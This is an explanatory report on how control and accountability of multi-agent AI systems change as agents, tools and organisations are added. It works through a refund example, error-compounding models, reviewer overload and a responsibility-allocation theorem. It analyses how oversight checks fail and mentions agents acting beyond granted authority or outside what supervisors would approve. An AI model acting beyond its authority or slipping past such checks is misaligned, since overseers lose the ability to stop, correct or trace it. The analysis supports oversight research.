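# Controllability and accountability in multi-agent AI systems as agents and tools are added

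## The claim and the terms it uses

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs that work on a task together, or at least affect one another's work. Companies use such systems to write software, process claims and answer customers. They keep adding programs, giving them access to more systems and letting them work longer with no person involved. Some researchers argue that as a system gains parts, it becomes harder to steer and its actions become harder to trace to somebody who answers for them. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a firm may be able to shut a system down in a second and still not know who should answer for what it did. It may also know exactly who answers but have no way of getting the money back.

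### Agents, tools and handoffs

An agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that other software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a program that sends a model one prompt and saves the answer is not an agent.

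Agents act through tools, which are functions, such as a database query or a payment, that an agent can call to read or change something outside itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on interrupting AI systems, says that a system with tools differs from an ordinary chatbot because it "does not merely describe an action but takes it".

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge, for example by sending messages or editing a shared file. Each running copy counts as a separate agent, so ten copies of one design are ten agents. Often an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns work to sub-agents. A handoff is the transfer of a task and its accompanying information from one agent to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025)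 gives the example of a new employee, for whom a personnel agent has to coordinate with one agent that sets up computer access and another that sets up pay. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

### Seeing, changing, stopping, undoing

Controllability is the degree to which responsible people can see what a system is doing, change it, stop it and undo its effects in time. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses a narrower notion, which requires that the system can represent its state to a controller and can accept and execute the controller's instructions. These conditions cover seeing, changing and stopping, but not undoing. For example, a system may obey every instruction it receives after making a payment, yet the payment may not be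 recovered. The controller may also be a human or "another external agent", so a sub-agent that obeys its orchestrator could meet both conditions even if no person can reach either agent.

A person needs more than a command line to change what a system is doing mid-task. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses "steerability" to mean an agent's ability to expose decision points where a person can redirect the work, and to respond when they do. It finds that current coding agents support this weakly, so users must choose between giving the agent full autonomy and supervising it constantly.

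Regulators have described stopping more plainly than any other part of control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button and override or reverse its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further by calling for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with.

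Undoing is the hardest control to add later. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an operation can be undone only if its designers preserved what is needed to reverse it. Whoever decides which operations an agent may perform therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, which of its mistakes will be permanent. The other controls can be crude. In the study's incidents, users who regained control generally did so from outside the product, with a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police.

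The words "in time" distinguish approvals from after-the-fact checks. An approval is a decision by a person or a program to let a proposed action go ahead. An after-the-fact check is an inspection of the action or the work once it is done. For example, a confirmation screen that appears after a payment is made looks like an approval but is, at best, an after-the-fact check.

### Answering for an outcome

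Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an outcome to someone entitled to judge it, and bear the consequences. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, take this definition from the governance scholar Mark Bovens and conclude that a log can provide evidence for this procedure but cannot replace it. They reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which safeguards a reader could clearly identify. Monitoring traces were clear in 37 documents, the placement of checkpoints in 6, means of recovery in 2, and a way for an affected person to challenge the outcome in 1. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and firms may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts only measure which safeguards these documents describe.

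The accountable party has to be a person or an organisation, since dismissing or fining an agent has no effect. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares an agent with a scientist trying to rescue a failed simulation. The scientist knows that a reckless shortcut may have consequences for her later, which makes her more careful before anything has gone wrong. When an agent does the job, accountability shifts to people who did not choose the action.

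Finding those people takes two separate inquiries: causal attribution, which establishes which agent and which step produced the outcome, and principal attribution, which establishes on whose authority the responsible agent acted. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which causal attribution fails: the trace has gaps, the trace is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, or there is no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help in the first two cases but not in the third, where investigators can only attribute the outcome to the participating agents as a set. Principal attribution fails for more ordinary reasons, such as several people sharing one login, and Reid and colleagues think mature identity standards can already fix these problems.

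According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), every existing accountability framework assumes that for any consequential outcome, at least one identifiable party was involved enough, and knew enough, to answer for it. The claim is, in effect, that this assumption stops holding as agents and tools are added, and that cases with no such party do not stay rare.

### Four ways to grow

"Adding parts" can mean four different things, and a firm can do any one of them without the others.

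Adding agents to a system adds handoffs, and adding tools widens what a single agent can reach. Switching off an approval adds automated steps between human decisions, even if nothing new is installed. *The Law of Stop* describes this automation as a scale. At the bottom, a system only proposes actions for a person to approve. Further up, it completes well-defined subtasks or hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the top, it runs continuously, subject only to a human override.

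The remaining way to expand a system is to add organisations. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

- Under singular governance one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents, and their logs do not join up unless somebody builds the means.
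- In open environments no central authority exists. An agent may meet counterparties whose owner nobody can establish, and the safest course is to treat all of them as possibly hostile.

The tier depends on where a firm chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are. A firm can misjudge its tier. For example, if a customer sends an AI assistant to deal with a shop's service agent, the shop's system now includes an agent that the shop does not govern.

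### One refund, four systems

An example from an invented retailer can show how these changes interact. A customer places a $900 order that includes a $90 kettle, then returns the kettle. The correct refund is $90, but the software mistakes the order total for the item's price and calculates a refund of $900.

At the start, the retailer has one agent, which reads the customer's email and the order record and drafts a refund. A clerk sees the draft and the order on her screen and can pay the refund, correct the amount or refuse it. If she pays an incorrect refund of $900, she answers to her manager, who is responsible for giving her enough time to check.

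Then the retailer gives the agent a payment tool and takes the clerk out of the process. The system has grown in two ways at once, by gaining a tool and by losing a human decision, and the retailer could have made one change without the other. If the tool held every refund above $200 for the clerk, this refund would still have waited for her approval. Without a limit, the $900 is paid in seconds. The last person who could have stopped it is whoever configured the tool, perhaps months earlier, and undoing the payment depends on the card company or the customer's goodwill. Causal attribution is still simple because there is one agent, one trace and one wrong figure. Principal attribution depends on which identity the agent uses. If it pays under the clerk's old login, the record shows the clerk's name, although she never saw the refund. If it has its own identity, tied to the head of refunds,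 the head of refunds is accountable.

Next the retailer splits the work among three agents under an orchestrator. The intake agent reads the email and notes that an item was returned, that the order value was $900, and that the purchase was made twelve days ago. The policy agent checks the date against the 30-day limit and replies that the return is eligible. The payment agent pays $900, the only amount in the note. Each agent has done its assigned work, but nothing in the system compares the payment with the customer's request. A supervisor watching the orchestrator could have halted the task, but only by realizing within a few seconds that something was wrong. A fixed handoff form with a required field for the returned item's price would have stopped it more reliably, because the field would have been empty. If a different team runs each agent, all three teams can show that their agent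 followed its instructions. If the retailer keeps the same three agents but names one owner for refunds as a whole, that person is accountable whichever agent made the mistake.

Last, the kettle's supplier joins with its own agent, which confirms faults and reimburses the retailer. As a safeguard, the retailer now holds refunds above $200 until the supplier confirms them. The supplier's agent returns a field marked "authorised", meaning that the supplier accepts the kettle back, but the retailer's payment agent treats it as clearance for the full amount. Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as an example of a label that can mean different things on the two sides of a handoff. The retailer can stop its own agents but cannot inspect or halt the supplier's, and if the supplier has already reimbursed $900, reversing that requires both firms. Within the retailer, the owner of refunds is still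 accountable. Between the firms, accountability depends on whether and how their contract covers such errors.

### Three mechanisms and a rival view

Those who expect growth to erode control and accountability propose three mechanisms.

An agent has **implicit delegated authority** when it can act through permissions it inherited or through another agent's request, although nobody granted it that power for the action in question. The payment agent moved $900 in response to a message about dates. Each further handoff adds another point where an agent can mistake a request for permission.

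**Weak checks on completed work** let errors spread. Agents can produce work faster than people can inspect it, and agents later in a chain tend to accept what earlier ones pass on. By the time someone looks, the action may be impossible to undo.

**Diffuse responsibility** means that so many parties contribute to an outcome that none is clearly accountable for it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) locates the problem between the layers of a system, where the orchestrator has nominal authority but little visibility into its sub-agents' reasoning, and each sub-agent has operational control but no wider context. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that it is unreasonable to expect the user at the start of a long delegation chain to audit the agents at the end.

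The rival view is that architecture and assigned ownership matter more than the number of parts. It has older roots in safety engineering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that accidents can come from poorly controlled interactions even when no single component is broken. Designers can limit these interactions. Ten agents that may all message one another have 45 possible pairings, but only nine if one is an orchestrator and the others report only to it. Ownership can also be designed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In practice, if the agent takes on liability, somebody behind it is liable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*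 assigns oversight of the whole chain to whoever operates the orchestration layer.

This view is most plausible under singular governance, where one organisation can impose the design. Reid and colleagues hold that the organisation can itself put controls in place for most of the failures they list at that tier. The view is less plausible across organisations, because the person who sees the need for a control may have no power to install it.

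Suppose an experimenter adds agents or tools but keeps the permissions, the checks and the named owner fixed. If people then catch fewer errors in time and trace fewer failures to someone who answers for them, that supports the claim about growth. The rival view gains support if changing the design or ownership makes most of the difference while the number of parts stays fixed, and if large systems with good designs do about as well as small ones. A mixed result is also possible, in which design keeps a growing system under control but only at a cost per added agent that rises until firms stop paying it. Ordinary comparisons of large and small deployments will seldom settle the matter, because a firm that adds a tool often removes an approval in the same week, as the retailer did.

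## Formal models of why control and accountability might fail with growth

A formal model derives conclusions from stated assumptions. It can show that a system made of good parts may still fail often, or that a way of assigning responsibility is inconsistent. Most of the disagreement about these models is about whether real systems satisfy the assumptions.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has twenty steps that must all succeed. If each step is 99% reliable and the steps fail independently, the task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99% per step, a task is more likely to fail than to succeed once it reaches 69 steps. If every new agent, tool or handoff adds steps, the task becomes more likely to fail as the system grows.

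Checks can offset the way errors compound across steps. If a check catches and repairs four in five errors, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 99%, and a chain of twenty such steps succeeds 82% of the time, about the same as four steps without checks.

Real checks also raise false alarms. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, an evaluation of the software company Leni's own product, gives a formula that includes them. With a check, the reliability of a step changes from p to

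p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where c is the share of errors that the check catches, r is the share of those that the system then repairs, f is the share of correct steps that set off a false alarm, and b is the share of false alarms in which the "repair" breaks something. Suppose the check that repairs four errors in five also flags 5% of correct steps, and the attempted repair spoils half of those. Twenty 95% steps then succeed 50% of the time. This is still better than 36%, but the same check applied to 99% steps would reduce their joint success from 82% to 58%, because there are few errors left to catch and many correct steps to spoil. A firm that upgrades its agents and keeps its old checks could therefore make the system worse.

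Few checks catch 80% of errors. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar found that Leni's check caught about 20% of errors, that the system repaired about three quarters of those, and that no false alarm did damage. These rates are for whole tasks. If a check on each step led to catches and repairs at the same rates, a process of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of being right before the check, would succeed about 42% of the time.

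### When steps and checks fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the steps fail independently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin flip. An agent takes two steps, each of which works half the time, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both work. But the true chance is 50% if both steps work only when the coin lands heads, and zero if one works only on heads and the other only on tails.

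The same uncertainty applies to the twenty steps. If each step is 99% reliable, the share of runs without a failure can be as low as 80%, if every failure falls in a different run, or as high as 99%, if all the failures fall in the same few runs. Multiplication gives 82%, near the bottom of that range. At 95% per step, the range is zero to 95%. Assuming independence is therefore fairly pessimistic if failures tend to cluster, and Lin and colleagues found some clustering in simulated household tasks. At every run length beyond a few steps, multiplying the step reliabilities understated how often two models completed a run without error.

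*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that agents' reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, attributes this to positive correlation between errors, and offers a formula in which correlation makes failure grow exponentially. That formula cannot be right if the error rate per step is fixed, because the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Twenty steps with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of at most 20%. A steeper fall means that the error rate is higher in long tasks, perhaps because later steps are harder or because early mistakes cause later ones. Some experimental evidence supports the second explanation, since models become less accurate when researchers plant wrong answers in their history.

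Many agents can also recover from errors, which simple multiplication does not account for. Wang and colleagues allow for this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. With no repairs, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% do. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on whether somebody notices and corrects an error in time. Even with only one agent, the retailer in the refund example raised the chance that an error would become irreversible by giving the agent a payment tool, and lowered the chance of repair by taking the clerk out of the process.

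Different checks can miss the same errors. Suppose two checks each catch four errors in five. If they miss errors independently, only one error in 25 gets past both, and a chain of twenty steps that are each 95% reliable before checking succeeds 96% of the time. If the second check misses exactly the errors the first one missed, the success rate stays at 82%, the same as with one check. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a second check depends on how often it fails on the errors the first one let through. A firm can learn very little about this from the second check's overall accuracy, even when that accuracy is excellent.

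When language models do the checking, their errors can be expected to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. In the refund example, a second payment agent that read the same intake note would have approved the same $900. A short program that compared the refund with the kettle's price in the order record would have stopped it. For a given number of checkers, the important choice is therefore what evidence each one sees.

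### Channels and handoffs

When every agent can talk to every other, the number of channels grows faster than the number of agents. A system of n agents then has n(n − 1)/2 channels, compared with n − 1 if one agent acts as a hub for all messages. Going from 10 agents to 20 raises the count from 45 to 190 without a hub, and from 9 to 19 with one. Software project managers have long used this count to explain why adding people can slow a team down. In a multi-agent system, each added channel is another place where an error or an unauthorised request could pass without the supervisor noticing.

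The channel count can overstate or understate how connected the agents are. *MESA* (2026), a study of security in multi-agent systems, points out that a system's configuration only fixes which agents may exchange messages. Which messages affect the result depends on the task and on how the system routes them, so many of the 45 channels may hardly matter. The count can also miss connections in a hub layout. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes that if the agents also share a memory, each of them may still see everything.

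A hub also has drawbacks. In the coordination tests in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, agents could communicate only with direct neighbours, and they reached agreement consistently only in the fully connected layout. A hub is also a single point of failure, because a mistake there can reach all nine other agents. A firm that chooses a hub for control, because it has the fewest channels to watch, may therefore lose some of the performance it added the agents to gain.

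Handoffs between agents can also lose information. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) asks whether a bank can later show how its agents reached a decision. Han defines a "verifiability gap" as the verification a decision requires minus the verification the bank can still supply by explaining or reconstructing the decision. The gap is zero if the bank can supply enough. Han expects longer chains of agents to widen the gap, because specialised agents encourage the bank to delegate larger decisions, which require more evidence, and each handoff can discard some of that evidence.

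In Han's model, each agent receives only what the previous one passed on. If each handoff preserves at most 80% of the information about the original case, at most 51% of what the first agent's note contained remains after three handoffs. Later agents cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. The intake agent's note left out the kettle's $90 price, so the policy and payment agents could not have recovered it from the note, however carefully they worked.

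The result depends on that restricted view. If the payment agent can open the original order, it no longer relies on the note alone, and the bound does not apply. Han accepts that the "underlying driver is causal dependence, not merely agent count."

Han also derives the minimum information a firm must retain, which is enough to distinguish between the different histories that could have produced a decision. If eight equally likely histories could lie behind a refusal, three bits are enough, less than it takes to store a single letter. Knowing in advance which distinctions an investigator will need is harder than storing the records, and Han warns that a firm can meet the minimum with records that are irrelevant to the decision.

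Han suggests closing the gap by restricting what agents may do alone, keeping faithful records of inputs, tool results and handoffs, or preserving the exact models, data and settings for a later rerun. A firm can usually do the first two itself. Rerunning an old decision is harder because an outside company often supplies the model and can change or withdraw it.

### More decisions than people can review

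Models based on compounding and channel counts leave out the people who approve the work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) treats approvers' attention as limited. It covers software teams in which agents write code changes, automated tests check the changes, and a person approves each one.

The argument depends on a distinction between authority and capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it, the result is irreversible or binding, and the organisation regards them as the one who decided, whether or not they understood it. Someone has capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what went into the decision, what it does and how it might go wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

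Let G be the rate at which the system generates decisions that need approval, and H the rate at which a person can properly verify them. While G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. As G rises above H, each decision gets less time. Beyond some multiple of H, written τH, the time is too short for real understanding, and reviewers approve changes because the tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review.

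For example, suppose a team has four reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing, and its agents produce 200 changes a day. The reviewers have 1,440 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes per change. If it takes 30 minutes to understand a change, they can properly review 48 a day, so G is slightly more than four times H. The problem will not be visible in the approval log, which records the same sign-off whether or not the reviewer studied the change.

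After a failure, an investigator can trace the whole chain of responsibility and find that each party did its job but none understood the change. The reviewer relied on test results, which came from an agent's report. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's schematic examples, the orchestrator considers a task complete when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks are open and the result has stayed stable over two confirmations. Another component accepts the words "tests: pass" as proof that the tests ran.

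In this model, the number of agents affects the burden only through G. Twenty agents that each make ten changes a day create the same burden as one agent that makes 200.

Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure the threshold τ. They consider this unnecessary because, for any fixed H, some value of G is high enough to cross the threshold. Their argument establishes that a limit exists, but the team above cannot use it to determine whether it has reached that limit. Seven minutes may be enough for a spelling correction but far too short for a change to a payment system. They also describe the loss of understanding as sudden rather than gradual, but offer no data for this.

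The argument applies only to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong, so a firm need not have people review every change. If only 40 of the 200 daily changes are of that kind, and the team accepts the other 160 when they pass tests, the reviewers have 36 minutes for each of the 40. This removes the vacuum without making the agents less productive.

The result also depends on how the organisation assigns responsibility. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that an individual must formally approve every decision, that the organisation attributes each decision to the individual who approved it, and that nobody owns a whole batch of decisions. They also assume that managers prefer speed to depth, and that G can outgrow any fixed H. The derivation fails without the requirement for individual approval. For example, the retailer's head of refunds can answer for refunds as a whole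 without having seen each one. Even in the vacuum, the reviewer named in the log can be identified, but that reviewer could not give an informed explanation, and it would not be fair to blame them.

The paper's most surprising argument is that adding automated tests can make things worse. When a team adds tests without adding reviewing time, reviewers have more green ticks to look at in the same number of minutes. Checking a tick is much quicker than reading code, so they read less code. In time the team comes to expect this, reviewers lose touch with the code, and H falls even though no reviewer has left.

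This may well happen, but the paper does not test this behavioural claim. Tests could instead catch routine faults and leave reviewers free to think about the difficult ones. Under Dastidar's formula, a test that catches real errors and rarely raises false alarms makes the system more reliable, regardless of how it affects reviewers. A firm's system could therefore fail less often even as fewer people are able to explain the remaining failures.

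Romanchuk and Bondar hold that better agents, better training and more tests only move the threshold, and that an organisation has three ways out:

- It can limit the flow of decisions to what people can verify. The team above would accept 48 changes a day and lose most of the benefit of its agents.
- It can make somebody responsible for a batch or a whole system. That person would answer for the day's release and accept that some of the 200 changes will be bad.
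- It can let the system deploy changes itself and treat the consequences as the organisation's liability.

The owner of a batch of 200 changes has no more time to understand each one than the reviewers had. This kind of ownership works only because the owner must instead understand the overall error rate, the quality of the tests and how to reverse a bad release. Romanchuk and Bondar admit that letting the system decide gives up on individual responsibility. They compare the situation to high-frequency trading, where automated trades outpaced human oversight and regulators introduced circuit breakers and other market-wide controls after failures.

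### A theorem about responsibility in feedback loops

Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga make a stronger claim in *The Accountability Horizon*, which appeared in April 2026. They argue that above a certain level of autonomy, no way of dividing responsibility among the participants in a system can meet four reasonable conditions. The participants can be people or AI agents, and each receives a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

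- **Attributability.** Only a participant who had a causal effect on the outcome can receive a share.
- **Foreseeability bound.** A participant's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant must receive a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In a hospital, for example, a diagnostic agent might inform a treatment agent, the treatment agent might advise a physician, and the physician's notes might go back to the diagnostic agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such a loop always produces some outcomes that depend only on its members, so nobody outside it can receive a share of the responsibility for them.

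They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by the degree, from zero to one, to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They take the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop as the loop's autonomy. They argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above one minus that figure, because every member's forecast depends on at least one agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from that member.

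If a loop has three members and an autonomy of 0.8, each member's foresight is at most 0.2, so each can take at most 20% of the responsibility. Together they can take 60%, but completeness requires 100%, so the deficit is 40%. In general, if |C| is the number of members in the system's smallest loop that includes both people and AI agents, that loop cannot satisfy the axioms when its autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/|C|.

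| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold | Largest total share at autonomy 0.8 | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 100% | none |
| 10 | 0.90 | 200% | none |

As the table shows, the deficit shrinks as the smallest loop gets larger. At a fixed level of autonomy, one person and one agent who respond to each other have a larger deficit than a loop of ten. Growth can still increase the deficit, because new channels can create shorter loops. When Tibebu and Shemtaga generated random systems, increasing the density of links without adding participants raised the average deficit among systems above the threshold from 0.11 to 0.28.

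The theorem also does not apply to systems without such loops, however many agents they contain. In one of the paper's examples, twenty officials and staff review the output of four AI systems, and nothing goes back to those systems during the same decision, so the impossibility does not arise at any level of autonomy. Although the paper uses general language about agentic AI, the theorem is about autonomy and feedback, and it gives little support to the claim that adding agents in itself destroys accountability.

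### Objections and replies

The foreseeability bound, which caps responsibility, is the weakest of the four axioms because it fails in ordinary cases that don't involve AI. For example, a driver who glances at her phone might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a lamp post. If she hits one and nobody else contributed, the bound limits her share of responsibility to 0.1% but completeness requires it to be 100%, so the axioms contradict each other even with one participant and no loop.

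This also undermines the paper's claim that acceptable divisions of responsibility always exist below the threshold. To prove it, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the participants' foresight values add up to at least one. They justify this with a principle from the law of causation, that the contributions of all the causes together account for all the responsibility. But how much someone contributed to an accident is a different quantity from how likely the accident was beforehand, as with the driver, who contributed everything but has a foresight value of 0.001.

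A defender could say that she only needed to foresee the risk of a crash, which is closer to how negligence law works. That would resolve the lamp post case, but it would also remove the basis for the threshold, because a hospital can foresee that a highly autonomous agent might harm a patient without being able to assign that harm a high probability.

The inference from autonomy to poor foresight is also doubtful. An agent can form its beliefs with no human input and still refuse 99% of a certain kind of claim, so anyone who has seen its record can predict a refusal. One inequality in the paper's appendix accounts for this by including how often the outcome ordinarily occurs, but the bound that produces the threshold omits that frequency.

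Another difficulty is that the theorem allows AI agents to bear shares of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate an autonomy of 0.175 for their hospital loop, well below the threshold of 0.67, and conclude that it is governable. By their own bound, however, the one physician in the loop can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility for some outcomes, so software must bear the rest. If only people and organisations can answer for an outcome, as the previous section's definition of accountability requires, that remaining share cannot be assigned to anyone.

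Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss several limits of their work. Their simulations of 3,000 random systems confirm only that the formulas agree with one another, and they say the next step is to estimate autonomy in deployed systems. The figures in their worked examples are not measurements. None of the three main examples exceeds the threshold. The closest, a group of trading agents, has an autonomy of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.67, and exceeds it only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the group's autonomy to represent a "near-future" system.

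Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human instructions and acting on its own, which they concede is less natural for some systems. They say that small departures from the mixture move the threshold only slightly, and that a weaker condition, based on how much a supervisor's information reveals about an agent's actions, gives the same result. The theorem also requires that feedback reach a stable state and that the links between participants stay fixed, so it does not cover systems whose feedback spirals or whose agents choose new partners while they work. They leave both cases to future research.

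The paper argues that better oversight would not solve the problem, because audits and oversight boards change how people divide responsibility but not what anyone could have foreseen. Transparency tools can help, but the paper classes their effect as a reduction in autonomy, since they bring the agent's beliefs and the supervisor's closer together. The claim that transparency cannot help "at a fixed autonomy level" is therefore true largely by definition, and a hospital could still get below the threshold by installing such a tool.

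Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider accepting less than full allocation. If the shares only have to reach 60%, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.8, so the example with a deficit of 0.4 would just pass. They resist this option because it leaves part of every such outcome unassigned, and they point out that courts can instead hold several defendants jointly liable for one harm.

The impossibility arises because the axioms assign responsibility to participants one at a time. The paper's most important concession is that assigning it to coalitions might restore full allocation. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility, in the paper's words, "dissolves entirely". A hospital that employs the physician and runs both agents is already such a group and can answer for the loop as a single party.

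## Experiments that add agents and tools

The formal models do not establish how often agents catch one another's mistakes or how much their errors overlap. Experiments can measure both by giving the same tasks to systems built in different ways. Nearly all such experiments score whether the system completed the task. They seldom test whether a person can stop the system, redirect it or undo its actions, so they provide only indirect evidence about control. They provide better evidence about weak checks, because they show which errors get through when nobody is monitoring the system.

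### One agent against teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to three sub-agents and checks what they return.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
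- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the sub-agents exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line administration. One model was withdrawn before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The researchers kept prompts and tools identical throughout and matched the reasoning budget at an average of 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Centralised teams solved about as many tasks as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The matched budget therefore cannot have covered all computation.

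The effect of using a team instead of a single agent depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, the centralised team solved 63.1% of tasks and the single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft crafting, the independent team solved 17.0% and the single agent 56.8%, a relative loss of 70%. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

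The traces suggest that the results depend on whether a task can be divided among agents. A financial question splits into parts, so one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials, craft. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a job that one agent could have done alone.

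| System | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the language model's general ability, the task, the number of agents and tools, and several measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation in success on configurations held out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A version that uses only general ability, tools and number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. The number of agents had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.49), although the main experiment used at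 most four agents.

The full model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but it did worse on newer language models. For all three tested on web research (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it predicted that the hybrid team would perform best, but a centralised or decentralised team did.

A more reliable pattern was that teams tended not to help once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule was correct in 15 of 16 cases from software repair and command-line work. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. If the rule continues to hold, better models will remove some of the reasons for building teams.

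### What error amplification measures

The study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under central coordination. However, independent teams do not make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues define two measures. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. Trace-level amplification, the source of the 17.2 and the 4.4, is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the execution traces. It can be much higher than task-level amplification because a team can waste a lot of work and still finish only slightly fewer tasks than a single agent.

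The trace-level measure also did not predict success, as its main effect in the statistical model is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). The test was weak because the researchers used a single amplification value for each architecture across all six benchmarks. With only five values, the model can hardly separate error amplification from other differences between the architectures.

The independent teams had no check on their work, not even a vote, so any agent's mistake could go straight into the output. In a centralised team, the orchestrator compares the sub-agents' reasoning before merging their results, so it can notice when two of them contradict each other or one has dropped a fact. Omissions of earlier information fell to 8.3%, from 15.8–25.2% for single agents, and contradictions fell to 9.1%, from 12.3–18.7%. On average, architectures with some form of cross-checking made 22.7%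 fewer factual errors, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare.

Coordination also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones. In hybrid teams, adding direct channels between agents to the central hub raised the rate to 12.4%.

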